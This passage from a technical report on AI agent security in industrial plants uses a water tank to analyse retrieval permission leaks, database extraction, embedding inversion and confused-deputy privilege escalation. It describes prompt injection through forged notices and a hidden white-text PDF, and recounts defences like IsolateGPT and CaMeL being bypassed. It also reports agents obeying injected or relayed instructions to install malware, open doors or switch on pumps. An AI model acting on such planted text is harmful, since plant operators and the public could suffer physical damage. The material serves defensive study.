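A network diagram shows which computers can reach the tank's PLC, and the asset inventory gives the PLC's model and software version. The logic diagram shows whether the PLC would reject a setpoint of 100%. The safety study records what would happen if the tank overflowed and which device should prevent it. Maintenance staff need all of this information, and someone planning to damage the tank would need it too.

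A plant can't change its pipework as easily as a stolen password, and it may run the same controllers for many years. A drawing stolen in 2026 could therefore still be mostly accurate in 2036. Temperatures, pressures and flow rates go out of date much faster, but CISA notes that they can reveal a plant's patterns of activity and that a model trained on them may retain them for longer.

Attackers already collect engineering files. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) describes a campaign against internet-exposed PLCs at American water, energy and government sites. The intruders copied project files, which hold a controller's program and configuration. A retrieval database may contain the same material for a whole site, along with documents that explain it in plain language.

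### How documents lose their permissions

On a file server, each folder has a list of the people who may open it. The ingestion program usually runs under an account that can read every folder, because it would otherwise miss documents. It puts all the passages into one index, without the access lists unless the designer copies those too. The agent then searches the index under its own account, which can read everything.

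Let D be all the passages, u the person asking, and R(p) the set of people who may read the document that passage p came from. The plant's original permissions would limit the search to

D_u = {p ∈ D : u ∈ R(p)}

but the merged index ranks the whole of D for every user. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the company running such a system becomes responsible for documents that other people wrote for other purposes. It adds that early releases of several vector databases had no authentication at all.

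Missing permissions are common in agent software generally. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,626 tools from three software ecosystems and found that 56.2% had no permissions of their own. Among 735 official plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents, the figure was 76.2%. These are mostly general-purpose tools, so the rate in industrial products could be quite different.

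### A contractor's question

Suppose a pump contractor has a login to the advisory agent so its technicians can look up manuals and old work orders. A technician asks what happens if the tank's pump fails to stop. The software retrieves two passages.

| Passage | Who may open the original | Similarity | Retrieved from merged index | Retrieved if software checks permissions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
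| Safety study of tank overflow | Safety engineers | 0.91 | Yes | No |
| Description of the pump's control logic | Control engineers | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Pump manual, fault-finding chapter | Staff and contractors | 0.84 | No | Yes |
| Work order for a relay repair | Staff and contractors | 0.72 | No | Yes |

According to the safety study, a separate high-level switch should stop the pump if the controller fails, but the switch is out of service until the autumn shutdown. The agent repeats this because it answers the technician's question. The technician has done nothing wrong, but now knows that the tank has lost its backup protection. An intruder using the technician's password could learn the same thing by asking the same question, which would look normal in any log.

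If the software removes forbidden passages only after ranking all the passages and taking the top two, nothing is left and the technician gets no answer. Removing them before ranking lets the software find the manual and the work order, which are more useful for repairing a pump anyway. Still, a technician about to work on this pump has a good reason to know that the switch is out of service, so a plant that restricts the safety study needs another way to tell the technician, such as the work permit.

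### Extracting a database through ordinary questions

An attacker can recover most of a small database by asking a series of questions, even if each answer reveals little. Zang and colleagues gave an agent ten tools, one of which searched a store of 200 records. Their attack program could ask 200 questions and received only the agent's final answers. It used names and identifiers from each answer in later questions to find new records. It recovered an average of 74.3% of the records across six datasets, or 66.3% when it had no descriptions of the agent's other tools.

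Allowing one question per record is generous to the attacker. With 1,000 records and the same limit of 200 questions, the program recovered a smaller share. From a plant database of a million passages, it would recover only a tiny fraction. But an attacker interested in one tank may need only a few dozen passages, and engineering documents refer to each other by equipment number, which could make it easy to get from one to the next. The datasets covered subjects such as medicine, finance and law, and nobody has yet measured this on plant documents.

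Defences that look for suspicious wording can miss attacks phrased as ordinary questions. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks against four defences. A model that screened incoming questions blocked most of the attacks but failed against one phrased this way. Discarding passages below a minimum similarity score worked better. At a threshold of 0.5 or more, nearly every attack retrieved almost nothing, but honest users also missed much of the material they needed.

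Qi and colleagues also found that databases storing facts as linked pairs, such as "pump 2 feeds tank 4", leaked more private information per word than ordinary documents. Asset lists often take this form.

In the tests by Zang and colleagues, telling the agent to refuse extraction attempts only reduced the share of medical records recovered from 82% to 58%, and of legal records from 74% to 63%. When permissions were enforced, the program recovered nothing above its account's level of access, but it still extracted much of what the account could read.

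### Rebuilding text from stored vectors

The vectors in an index look like meaningless lists of numbers, but researchers can turn many of them back into text. In a method called vec2text, a model first guesses the text from a stolen vector e. The software computes the vector of that guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two vectors to correct the guess:

x_{t+1} = C(e, φ(x_t), e − φ(x_t), x_t)

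Here x_t is the current guess, φ is the embedding model and C is the correcting model. The software repeats the step until the guess stops getting closer to e. The attacker must be able to run text through the same embedding model, which any customer can do if the model is commercial.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried to recover text from embeddings produced by current commercial models. With up to five corrections, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, matching the originals exactly except for capitals and spacing. With Mistral's embedding model, the figures were 31.6% and 18.5%.

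These texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, while a passage from a manual may run to several paragraphs. Short pieces of program code were harder to recover than prose, which is mildly reassuring for control logic. The researchers did not separately measure how well the method recovers names and numbers. This matters because a reconstruction that gives an alarm limit as 85% instead of 95% would match the original text almost perfectly but get the value an attacker wanted wrong.

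Newer versions of the attack also need less data. Vec2text needs about five million pairs of texts and vectors for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents a method that works on any embedding model without separate training, and reports a leakage rate above 80% on emails from the energy company Enron. *ALGEN* (2025) needs only a few samples. *ALGEN* also describes three ways to obtain vectors: requesting an excessive number of them through legitimate access, compromising the connection between an agent and its database, and exploiting a database that an insider has misconfigured.

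Some proposed protections are weak. One multiplies every vector by a secret number, but as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out, an attacker can undo this by dividing each vector by its length. If the secret number is 7, the manual's vector from the earlier example, (0.8, 0.6), becomes (5.6, 4.2), which has length 7. Dividing by 7 restores the original. Adding random noise makes vec2text less effective, but enough noise also disturbs the ranking of search results.

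In many plants, an attacker would not need to invert the vectors. A retrieval system usually stores the text next to them, because it has to pass the text to the model, so a thief who copies the whole database can read it directly. Inversion matters most when a company keeps its documents on site but sends the vectors to an outside service, believing they reveal nothing.

### How far engineering knowledge limits attacks

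A leak does more harm when it gives attackers something they lack. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, and that engineering knowledge is "the scarce ingredient". If so, documents that explain how a plant works could be more useful to an attacker than a connection to its controllers.

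The argument relies on cases from Kaspersky's review. At an Israeli food plant, attackers changed the settings of a refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide reached the compressors and destroyed them. Rebuilding the system took most of a week. Kaspersky ICS CERT concludes that the attackers had a considerable understanding of industrial refrigeration and its safety weaknesses. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, was much cruder. An error in its location check made it delete itself, and its function for raising chlorine levels only added a block of text to a configuration file.

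This contrast is weaker evidence than it first appears. ZionSiphon's code for communicating with controllers was also unfinished, and that part is supposed to be easy. In the refrigeration case, the attackers' knowledge is mostly inferred from the damage they did. The case therefore can't show how many other intruders had similar knowledge but failed because they lacked access.

The claim would be weaker if people who knew little about a process caused serious physical harm, or if attackers who had a plant's full documentation still failed because they could not reach its controllers. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity* (2026) describes a Polish schoolboy who derailed trams and a similar incident in Taiwan that delayed four trains by 48 minutes. These cases suggest that some systems are so poorly protected that modest knowledge is enough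 to disrupt them, though the schoolboy may have known a good deal about trams.

Disruption also seems to require less knowledge than destruction. Turbines are built to be stopped, so an intruder may be able to shut one down without knowing how to destroy it. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), recent attacks on exposed industrial devices in the United States disrupted operations and caused financial loss in several cases. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack that shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a plant supplying heat to about 50,000 people.

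The claim is therefore more convincing for deliberate, lasting damage than for disruption. Anyone who can write the tank's setpoint can try to make the tank overflow, and they could learn from the safety study whether the attempt was likely to work. An intruder can also learn such things by making small changes and watching how the process responds.

Language models may make general engineering knowledge easier to obtain. During an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, a model identified an industrial gateway for an attacker who had been looking for data to steal. Kaspersky expects attackers to exploit the industrial knowledge that public models are accumulating. If it is right, more of what attackers still lack will be details of a particular plant, which are easiest to find in the plant's own documents.

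### Limiting what the database gives out

The most direct defence restores the permissions that ingestion removed. The agent passes on the identity of the person asking, and ordinary software checks each passage against that person's current rights before ranking. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends checking again before a passage enters the model's input, because permission rules can do little to control what a model writes after that. The check slows each search slightly and depends on accurate access lists. Old scanned drawings may have none, so the plant must either hide them from most users or have someone classify them. Users may also mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one. A note that some results were withheld would help them, but it would also reveal that restricted documents exist.

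Separate indexes are easier to verify. If the contractor's agent has no credentials for the engineering index, a faulty filter can't expose it. But diagnosing a fault that involves both the pump and its control logic may then require two searches by two people. Documents that several groups need must also go into several indexes, and a withdrawn procedure may remain in one of them.

A plant can leave its most sensitive documents out of the retrieval database. Network diagrams and detailed safety studies are good candidates, because relatively few people need them and those people usually know where to find them. For everyone else, the agent could name the person responsible for a document without quoting it. But an agent that can't read the tank's safety limits may recommend a setpoint outside them. It also has less genuine evidence to contradict a forged notice, so protecting against leaks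 can make poisoning easier.

Query logs can reveal extraction that no single question would expose. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI systems, recommends recording the query, the identity of the user or agent, the access decision and its reason, and the identifiers and versions of the sources. Counting the different documents each account retrieves would help detect extraction, which reaches more of the database than normal work does. In one comparison by Zang and colleagues, 200 medical exam questions reached 41% of the records, while 200 extraction questions reached 82%. An engineer preparing for a major shutdown may also read widely, so someone has to investigate any alerts based on these counts. The log is also sensitive, since it shows what worries the staff and which documents address those worries.

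Local hosting keeps documents and questions away from outside companies. CISA advises plants to avoid sharing sensitive data with externally hosted models and to ask suppliers whether their products can run on site. The plant then has to buy and maintain the hardware, and it may have to use a less capable model. Local hosting would not affect the pump contractor's question, because the technician already has a valid login.

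## How an agent with few privileges can act through one with many

The pump contractor's technician learned about the tank's broken switch because the advisory agent searched with its own account, which could open more documents than the technician's. The same arrangement can also let someone change equipment. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its high privileges induces it to use them on their behalf. They knew about this problem long before language models existed.

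### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told a story he called nearly true, from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run the company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its use, so the engineers gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held Tymshare's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the company lost its billing information.

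According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company and could not keep the two apart, so it used the company's permission to open a file the customer had chosen. Checking for the billing file's name inside the compiler would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare later let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

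Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. Customers would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and they could give it one for the billing file only if they already had it.

The compiler's code was correct when written but became unsafe when somebody later gave the compiler the extra permission. The engineers could have noticed this only by examining every situation in which it wrote a file. A plant faces much the same problem when it gives a working agent one more tool.

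### The same problem among agents

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways agents differ from Hardy's compiler. First, an agent's decisions depend on its input text and vary from run to run. Second, authority is spread over people, companies, agents and services, and no single operating system oversees all of it. Third, the hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's output. Whoever forged the sensor notice never contacts the control agent, whereas Hardy's customer had to run the compiler.

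In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary. The finance agent has a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can confirm which agent is calling, but it can't detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

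### A definition of privilege escalation

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, give a formal model that covers both cases. It has four sets: users U, agents A, tools T and retrieval databases D. An agent a can receive three kinds of input:

- (u, q, a), a query q from user u
- (t, a, res), a result from tool t
- (d, a, ret), a passage from database d

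It can take two kinds of action:

- (a, t, args), a call to tool t with particular arguments
- (a, a′, msg), a message to another agent a′

A user's query starts a round. The agents respond with actions, the actions produce new inputs, and the round ends when no agent takes a further action. Let T_q be the smallest set of actions that fulfils query q. An action τ is a privilege escalation if

τ ∉ T_q

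The definition doesn't depend on whether the agent had permission, and it also covers messages and arguments. If the operator asks the agents to keep the tank at its normal level, writing a setpoint of 80% is in T_q. The forged notice's 20-point correction leads the advisory agent to recommend 100% instead. Writing 100% uses the same tool, account and permission as writing 80%, but it lies outside T_q, as does the message recommending it. By this definition, the advisory agent, which can't change the setpoint itself, has escalated its privileges before the control agent does anything.

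Nobody has a list of T_q while the system is running. Ji and colleagues say that an oracle defines it, meaning an imagined judge who always knows what a request needs. The definition is therefore useful for classifying attacks after the fact, but a defence has to approximate it with rules. (Theirs, SEAgent, tracks the flow of information between agents and tools and blocks forbidden paths.)

The researchers derive one attack route from each of the five kinds of input and action by asking what happens if an attacker controls its content.

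| What the attacker controls | Attack | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A user's query | Direct prompt injection | Someone with a guest login types instructions to the control agent |
| A tool's result | Indirect prompt injection | A web page that an agent opens contains instructions |
| A retrieved passage | Retrieval poisoning | The forged sensor notice |
| A message between agents | Confused deputy | The advisory agent passes on the false correction |
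| An agent's tool call | Unauthorised action by an untrusted agent | An add-on agent from an unknown supplier writes the setpoint itself |

The tank attack uses two of these routes, because a poisoned passage produces the message that misleads the control agent.

The list is complete only under the model's assumptions. One is that the tools come from a trusted source, which excludes tools with malicious code. Another is that only third-party agents may carry hostile instructions from the start. The researchers also assume that agents exceed their privileges only when hostile input prompts them to. This excludes agents that overreach unprompted, a separate problem with its own recorded incidents. It also excludes honest mistakes in the input, such as a misprinted calibration table from a real supplier.

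The attacker in the threat model is someone like a former contractor, who knows the system's architecture and all its tools but can't alter the AI models or interfere with the software while it runs.

### The tank as a graph

Drawn as a graph, the tank's agents form a single chain:

supplier notice → document agent → retrieval database → advisory agent → control agent → setpoint

Each arrow, or edge, means the thing on the left can affect the thing on the right. The plant permits each one for a good reason.

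| Edge | Why the plant permits it | What the plant loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice → document agent | Suppliers need to report faults | A person has to receive the notices |
| Document agent → database | Filing is the agent's job | New notices wait until a person files them |
| Database → advisory agent | Advice should take account of the documents | The agent sees only the current level |
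| Advisory agent → control agent | Recommendations should take effect quickly | A person has to pass them on |
| Control agent → setpoint | The agent exists to adjust the tank | An operator enters each setpoint |

Together the edges form an attack path, a chain of permitted steps from something an attacker can change to something the attacker wants to change. Anyone who can send a notice can influence the setpoint without stealing a password or exploiting a software fault.

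Because the chain has no branches, removing any one edge cuts it. The plant can choose the cheapest, which will often be the one where a person has to do something a few times a month and not every few minutes. Making an edge less reliable is much weaker than removing it. Suppose a filter on incoming notices stops nine forgeries in ten. If each forgery had an independent chance of passing, someone who sent 20 of them would get at least one through with probability

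1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The chances would not be independent, since a filter that catches one wording tends to catch similar ones. But an attacker can vary the wording, and can learn from failures if the filter sends a rejection.

Real plants will have more edges than this. Suppose an engineer gives the control agent its own search tool to look up pump limits. The database now connects directly to the control agent, so removing the link from the advisory agent no longer protects the tank. The plant would have to cut an edge that both paths share, either one of the two that lead into the database or the one that leads to the setpoint. A memory that several agents can read and write also adds edges, which may be missing from the diagram.

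An insider may not need to break into anything. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes a threat that requires only a configuration change, and whoever assembles the text an agent receives can already make that change.

### Why checking each agent alone misses the path

Suppose the plant's security team reviews the agents one at a time. The two agents that read documents can't change the tank. The control agent can, but it never reads anything from outside the plant. A reviewer could approve all three without making a mistake about any of them.

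The reviews fail because an agent can influence systems it has no permission to change. An access list correctly shows that the document agent has no permission to write setpoints, but not that the agent can change a database that changes a recommendation that changes a setpoint. To find this path, the team has to start at the setpoint and trace back through everything that can affect it until they reach something an outsider can write.

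*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) calls security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe system. The number of possible links grows much faster than the number of agents. Three agents that can all message each other have 6 one-way links, and ten have 90. The paper is partly about more exotic dangers, such as agents that hide messages to each other in ordinary text, but the tank example doesn't depend on them.

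A person who approves actions can miss the path for the same reason. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) notes that approval screens may show the tools each agent uses but not the whole sequence across agents. At the tank, for example, the screen might read "raise setpoint to correct sensor error" without showing where the correction came from. A language model generated the paper's catalogue of threats and an expert reviewed it, so it is a list of things to check, not evidence of how often they happen.

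### A front door that opens for strangers

Ji and colleagues tested attacks of this type in a simulated smart home, using agent systems that already had defences. The agent could read messages left by guests, open the front door and grant people access to it. The attacker was a guest who was allowed to leave messages but not to open the door.

SecAlign uses a model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions. The researchers combined the owner's request to read messages with a guest's instruction to open the door and found that the attack remained practical. They attribute this to the system's failure to separate the two users' text.

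IsolateGPT gives each tool its own isolated component, and a central hub plans the work and flags any tool call outside the plan. Nothing isolates the hub, so hostile text in a passage it retrieved made the system open the door. The isolation around the tools also failed in one case, when the hub started a temporary component to handle the intermediate steps of a multi-step task. That component could call the door tool without the usual check.

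The attack on CaMeL is the most similar to the tank example. In CaMeL, a privileged model plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, before anything reads the guest's message, and a separate model without tools handles untrusted text. The owner asked the agent to read a message containing his daughter's ID and then give her access. CaMeL planned those two steps and carried them out in order, but text added to the message had replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's, so the door system gave the attacker access. A fixed plan protects the choice of actions, and the attacker only needed to change a value. The control agent could likewise follow its plan of reading a recommendation and then writing a setpoint, and still write the wrong number.

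These were demonstrations, but the researchers also measured success rates with InjecAgent, a collection of test cases in which hostile text is meant to make an agent misuse its tools. They compared hostile text in a tool's result with hostile text in a retrieved passage.

| Intended harm | Tool result, no defence | Retrieved passage, no defence | Retrieved passage, IsolateGPT hub | Retrieved passage, IsolateGPT tool component |
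|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 7% | 50% | 51% | 3% |
| Physical | 22% | 80% | 55% | 5% |
| Data security | 19% | 58% | 43% | 6% |

The undefended agent followed hostile text far more often when the text came from a retrieval database. IsolateGPT stopped every attack that came through a tool's result in these tests, but its hub did little or nothing against the same kind of text in a retrieved passage. A good defence for one edge can evidently leave the adjacent one open. The rates probably overstate the danger in one respect, because the tests simulated the retrieval, so the attacker didn't have to get a search to return the passage. In the tank example, the search has already returned the forged notice.

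Ji and colleagues built a multi-agent example on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to one another. A home has an agent that controls the locks, and the user installs a web browser from an outside supplier that comes with a search agent. The search agent has no access to the locks, but it has hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. The lock agent receives this request and unlocks the door. A search agent without hidden instructions can cause the same result if it reads a web page that contains hostile ones.

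The attack also worked on standard AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents message each other individually. Ji and colleagues conclude that the weakness is pervasive, but that is a broad claim to base on three frameworks, two of them from the same project. They ran this part as a case study because no large benchmark existed. It shows that a lock agent will sometimes obey a stranger's agent, but they report no success rates.

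### Requests from other agents

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 18 models in which an attacker tried to make an agent install malware on the computer it was running on. In the first test, the attacker typed the instruction directly to an agent that could run system commands. In the second, the researchers hid the instruction in a document in the agent's retrieval database, and an innocent user asked a question that retrieved it. The third test used two agents. One could read the document but not run commands, and it could send requests to the other, which could run commands but never saw the document.

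| Route of the instruction | Vulnerable models |
|---|---|
| Typed directly | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Poisoned retrieval | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Request from another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 resisted the poisoned document when one agent did everything, but ran the malware when the request came from another agent. In the tests with poisoned documents, every vulnerable model still gave the user a correct answer, so nothing in the conversation would have revealed the attack.

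The researchers tried six versions of the instruction, with up to three runs each, and counted a model as vulnerable if the attack succeeded even once. A model compromised in one of 18 runs therefore counts the same as one compromised in all of them. The results for single versions are more informative. The most effective version delivered through poisoned retrieval succeeded on 78% of models, and the most effective version delivered through a second agent succeeded on all of them.

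Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents and are less cautious with their instructions. That may be right, but the sender was not the only difference between the two tests. The first agent passed on the command without the urgent, manipulative sentences that surrounded it in the document, and those sentences may have made some models more cautious. The second agent's role was also simply to carry out the instructions it received, and a plant might well give its control agent a similar role. Under either explanation, the system with two agents was no safer than the system with one.

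All 18 models date from July 2025 or earlier, so the percentages describe models that plants would now consider old. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) studies messages between agents that misleadingly claim somebody has approved a protected action. It recommends that software check such claims against an independent record. At the tank, the software would look up whether an engineer had approved the new setpoint instead of relying on a message that says so.

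### How the arrangement of agents changes the risk

The most systematic comparison of different arrangements, which includes some newer models, is *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026). Hagag, Anderson and colleagues gave the same harmful requests to a single agent and to teams of agents, in 13 configurations. The tasks involved using a web browser, writing code and operating a desktop computer. The attacker was the user, who made the requests openly, so the experiment measured whether the agents would refuse. It didn't test poisoned documents or hostile agents.

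In a star, a central agent assigns every step and the others report back to it. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a mesh, all the agents communicate directly with one another. The table gives the share of harmful tasks completed by GPT-4o, the main model in the study.

| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star, one general executor | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
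| Star, two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

A system that divided browser work between two specialist agents was 3.8 times as likely as a single agent to complete a harmful task. It also completed slightly more harmless tasks (95.2%, compared with 92.9% for the single agent), so a plant that tested only whether its agents did their jobs would have chosen the more dangerous design.

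Hagag and colleagues' explanation is that the central agent breaks a harmful request into small steps, and each specialist sees only its own step, such as clicking a button, which looks harmless. In the mesh, every agent saw the whole task and could refuse it. The chain for code went from design to coding, review and testing, as in a normal engineering team, so a harmful request may have looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

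The star arrangement was the least safe of the three for browser work but the safest for the other two kinds of work. The desktop figures are based on only 44 harmful tasks, so the rise from 4.5% to 9.1% means an increase from two tasks to four.

Shared memory didn't reliably reduce harm. The researchers tested two arrangements in each of the three environments. Letting agents see more of each other's work consistently reduced harm in one of the six cases, increased it in two and had no clear effect in three. For code, full sharing raised the rate of harm from 17.5% to 23.8% in a star arrangement and lowered it from 20.6% to 15.0% in a mesh. Some of the other changes were only one or two percentage points, too small to mean much given that a spot check of the scoring found 7% of results needed correction.

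The choice of model mattered at least as much as how the agents were arranged. GPT-5.4, the newest of the six models, completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks in any configuration and none of the coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at or below 7% on browser tasks. With two specialists, Qwen3-VL rose from 9% to 40% and Llama 70B from 27% to 42%. Even strong models became more vulnerable in some desktop tests.

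The result for GPT-5.4 is reassuring about malicious users but less reassuring about the tank, because a model can refuse a harmful request only if it can recognise the harm. The sensor notice doesn't ask for anything harmful, and an agent that could see the whole chain would find a supplier's correction, a sensible recommendation and a matching setpoint. The three agents at the tank share one weakness with the teams in the experiment. The control agent sees only the final step, so it is even less likely to notice a problem than an agent that could also read the notice.

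### When dividing the work helps

Many engineers would still say that several narrow agents are safer than one agent with every tool, and the principle is sound. If one agent both read supplier notices and wrote setpoints, hostile instructions in a notice could reach the setpoint tool in one step. With three agents, the instructions would have to get through two handovers, and the document agent can't write a setpoint whatever instructions it reads.

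Some evidence suggests that dividing work between agents can make attacks less likely to succeed. In the browser tests, a central agent with one general executor completed half as many harmful tasks as a single agent. Lupinacci and colleagues also repeated their attacks on three models with a tool that could only test a network connection. When one agent both read the hostile text and used the tool, the attack still worked because the model copied the attacker's command into the tool's input. When two agents divided the work, the second took only the network address from the request and ignored the rest, and the attack failed on all three models.

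It succeeded again on all three when the researchers replaced the tool with a file-search program that has an option for running other programs. The agents' roles hadn't changed, and the new tool sounded almost as harmless as the old one. The limited range of things the old tool could do had protected the system, and an engineer has to establish that range by checking every option a tool accepts.

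*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes a stricter test. The designer must assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes, and the agent must still be unable to exceed the authority somebody explicitly gave it. Only controls outside the model can meet this requirement, because the model's own caution offers no protection once an attacker controls its output. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) reports experiments consistent with this. Attackers who compromised a validator, an agent that reviews proposed actions, could bypass the review, but authorisation rules enforced by the system's structure still prevented the action. The comparison of individual rules used only one random seed, so how much each rule contributes is less certain. Adding a reviewing agent to the tank would probably help less than adding a rule in ordinary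 software.

Even the stricter test isn't sufficient for the tank, because the plant has given the control agent authority to write any setpoint. An attacker who made it write 100% would not exceed that authority. The harm has to lie outside what the agent is allowed to do. Let M be all the messages the advisory agent could send, w(m) the setpoint that takes effect after message m, and S the set of safe setpoints. Dividing the work contains a compromised advisory agent if

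w(m) ∈ S for every m ∈ M

Nobody can show that this condition holds if the control agent reads free text and can write any number. If ordinary software accepts only setpoints from 70% to 85%, and engineers have established that the whole range is safe, the condition holds for every message, including those an attacker wrote. The forged notice could still raise the tank to 85%. Dividing the work among agents makes such a limit easier to set. An agent that controls one tank needs only that tank's range, while a general agent for the whole plant would need permission for every setpoint its tasks might require.

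## From an agent's command to a physical effect

If the plant has not set the limit of 70% to 85%, the control agent can request a setpoint of 100%. The request passes through several programs and a controller before it reaches the pump, and any of them could reject it.

### From the tool call to the pump

The control agent's tool call specifies the tank and the value. The software around the model checks the call's format and, if configured to, asks a person for approval. It then passes the call to a connector, a program that translates tool calls into requests the plant's software accepts. A Model Context Protocol server is one kind of connector.

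The connector logs in to the SCADA server with its own account and requests a change to a tag, a single named value such as a level, a setpoint or a pump's on-off state. The SCADA server looks up which PLC holds that value and where in its memory, and sends the PLC a short message in an industrial protocol. The PLC reads the new setpoint and, because the level is below it, switches on the pump.

| Component | What it receives | What it can check |
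|---|---|---|
| Agent software | A tool name, a tank and a value | The format, and whether the tool needs a person's approval |
| Connector | The same request | Whether the tank exists, and any limits its developer added |
| SCADA server | A request from the connector's account to change a tag | Whether the account may change that tag, and any limits on the tag |
| PLC | A memory location and a number | Whether the location exists, and any limits in its program |

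The agent software may have a record that the recommended change relied on a supplier's notice, but the connector doesn't receive that record and the PLC has nowhere to store it. They can therefore check only the number, not the reason for the change. A limit in the PLC's program applies to every request that reaches the PLC, including those that bypass the connector and its limits.

Translation can also cause errors without an attacker. PLCs often store a percentage as a whole number of tenths, so 80% becomes 800. If the connector's developer doesn't know this, the connector will write 80. The PLC will treat that as 8%, and the pump will stay off until the tank is nearly empty.

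With a setpoint of 100%, the tank's level rises from 80% at one percentage point every 30 seconds, so it takes ten minutes to fill. If the sensor can't read higher than 99%, the error never reaches zero, and the pump keeps running while the tank overflows. An operator who restores the old setpoint in the ninth minute prevents this. The false setpoint that the agent writes therefore does damage only if it stays in effect long enough for the tank to overflow.

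### Why controllers accept commands from strangers

Modbus, an industrial protocol still in wide use, dates from 1979, when its messages travelled along a cable between nearby devices. In its original form, a message that changes a value contains a device number, a code for the operation, a memory location, the new value and a checksum. It has no field for a password or proof of who sent it. The checksum detects errors caused by electrical noise on the cable, but anyone can calculate a correct checksum for their own message.

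This design was reasonable for its time because someone who could connect to the cable was usually already in the plant and could have turned a valve by hand. Manufacturers later sent much the same messages over Ethernet so that existing equipment would still work, and a sender no longer had to be in the building.

Newer protocols such as OPC UA can authenticate the sender and encrypt the message, and Modbus now has a secure version. But both ends of the connection must support these features, and a plant may keep a controller for decades. Someone must also manage the certificates that identify each device, because an expired certificate can block a legitimate command.

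Authentication would stop an intruder who sends messages straight to the tank's PLC, but not the attack with the forged notice, because the real SCADA server sends that command at the request of the connector's real account.

The SCADA server is also valuable to an intruder because it usually logs in to each controller once and keeps the session open between polls. Gateways, which relay messages between networks or kinds of software, often do the same. Anyone who takes control of a gateway can use it as a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler, by sending commands through its open sessions. The intruder doesn't need the controllers' passwords, and each controller will treat the commands as the gateway's own.

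The account a connector uses determines how many of these rights an agent gets. A developer who uses an administrator's account to get the connector working may expose every controller the server can reach.

### A hidden instruction and a mock pump

In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (July 2025), the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet demonstrated a route from a document to a SCADA tag. The researcher installed an open-source connector that lets Claude Desktop, Anthropic's assistant program, read and write tags in WinCC, a Siemens SCADA product. The demonstration used Claude Sonnet 4 and replaced WinCC with a simple mock-up.

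In the scenario, an engineer used the same assistant for email and for the plant, and asked it to summarise a PDF attached to a message. The PDF looked like a request for a pay rise, but it also contained an instruction in small white letters on a white background. The assistant summarised the visible request and then used the connector to switch on a pump. No confirmation prompt appeared because the engineer, tired of such prompts, had earlier chosen to always accept this kind of action.

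According to veganmosfet, the weakness was that agents don't separate data from instructions, and the connector had no bug. The article recommends read-only access by default and explicit confirmation of every action. Read-only access is the stronger protection because it would have kept the pump off whatever the PDF contained. The scenario already had a confirmation step, but the engineer had turned it off.

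The evidence is limited to a mock-up and one model that is now old. The pump was a value in a program, and the damage to factory machines was part of a fictional scenario that veganmosfet wrote for the test. The article gives no success rate, so the result shows that such an attack can work but not how often. A real PLC might also have rejected the command to start the pump.

This exact attack would be harder at the tank, where no single agent both reads outside documents and writes setpoints.

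### From an accepted write to lasting harm

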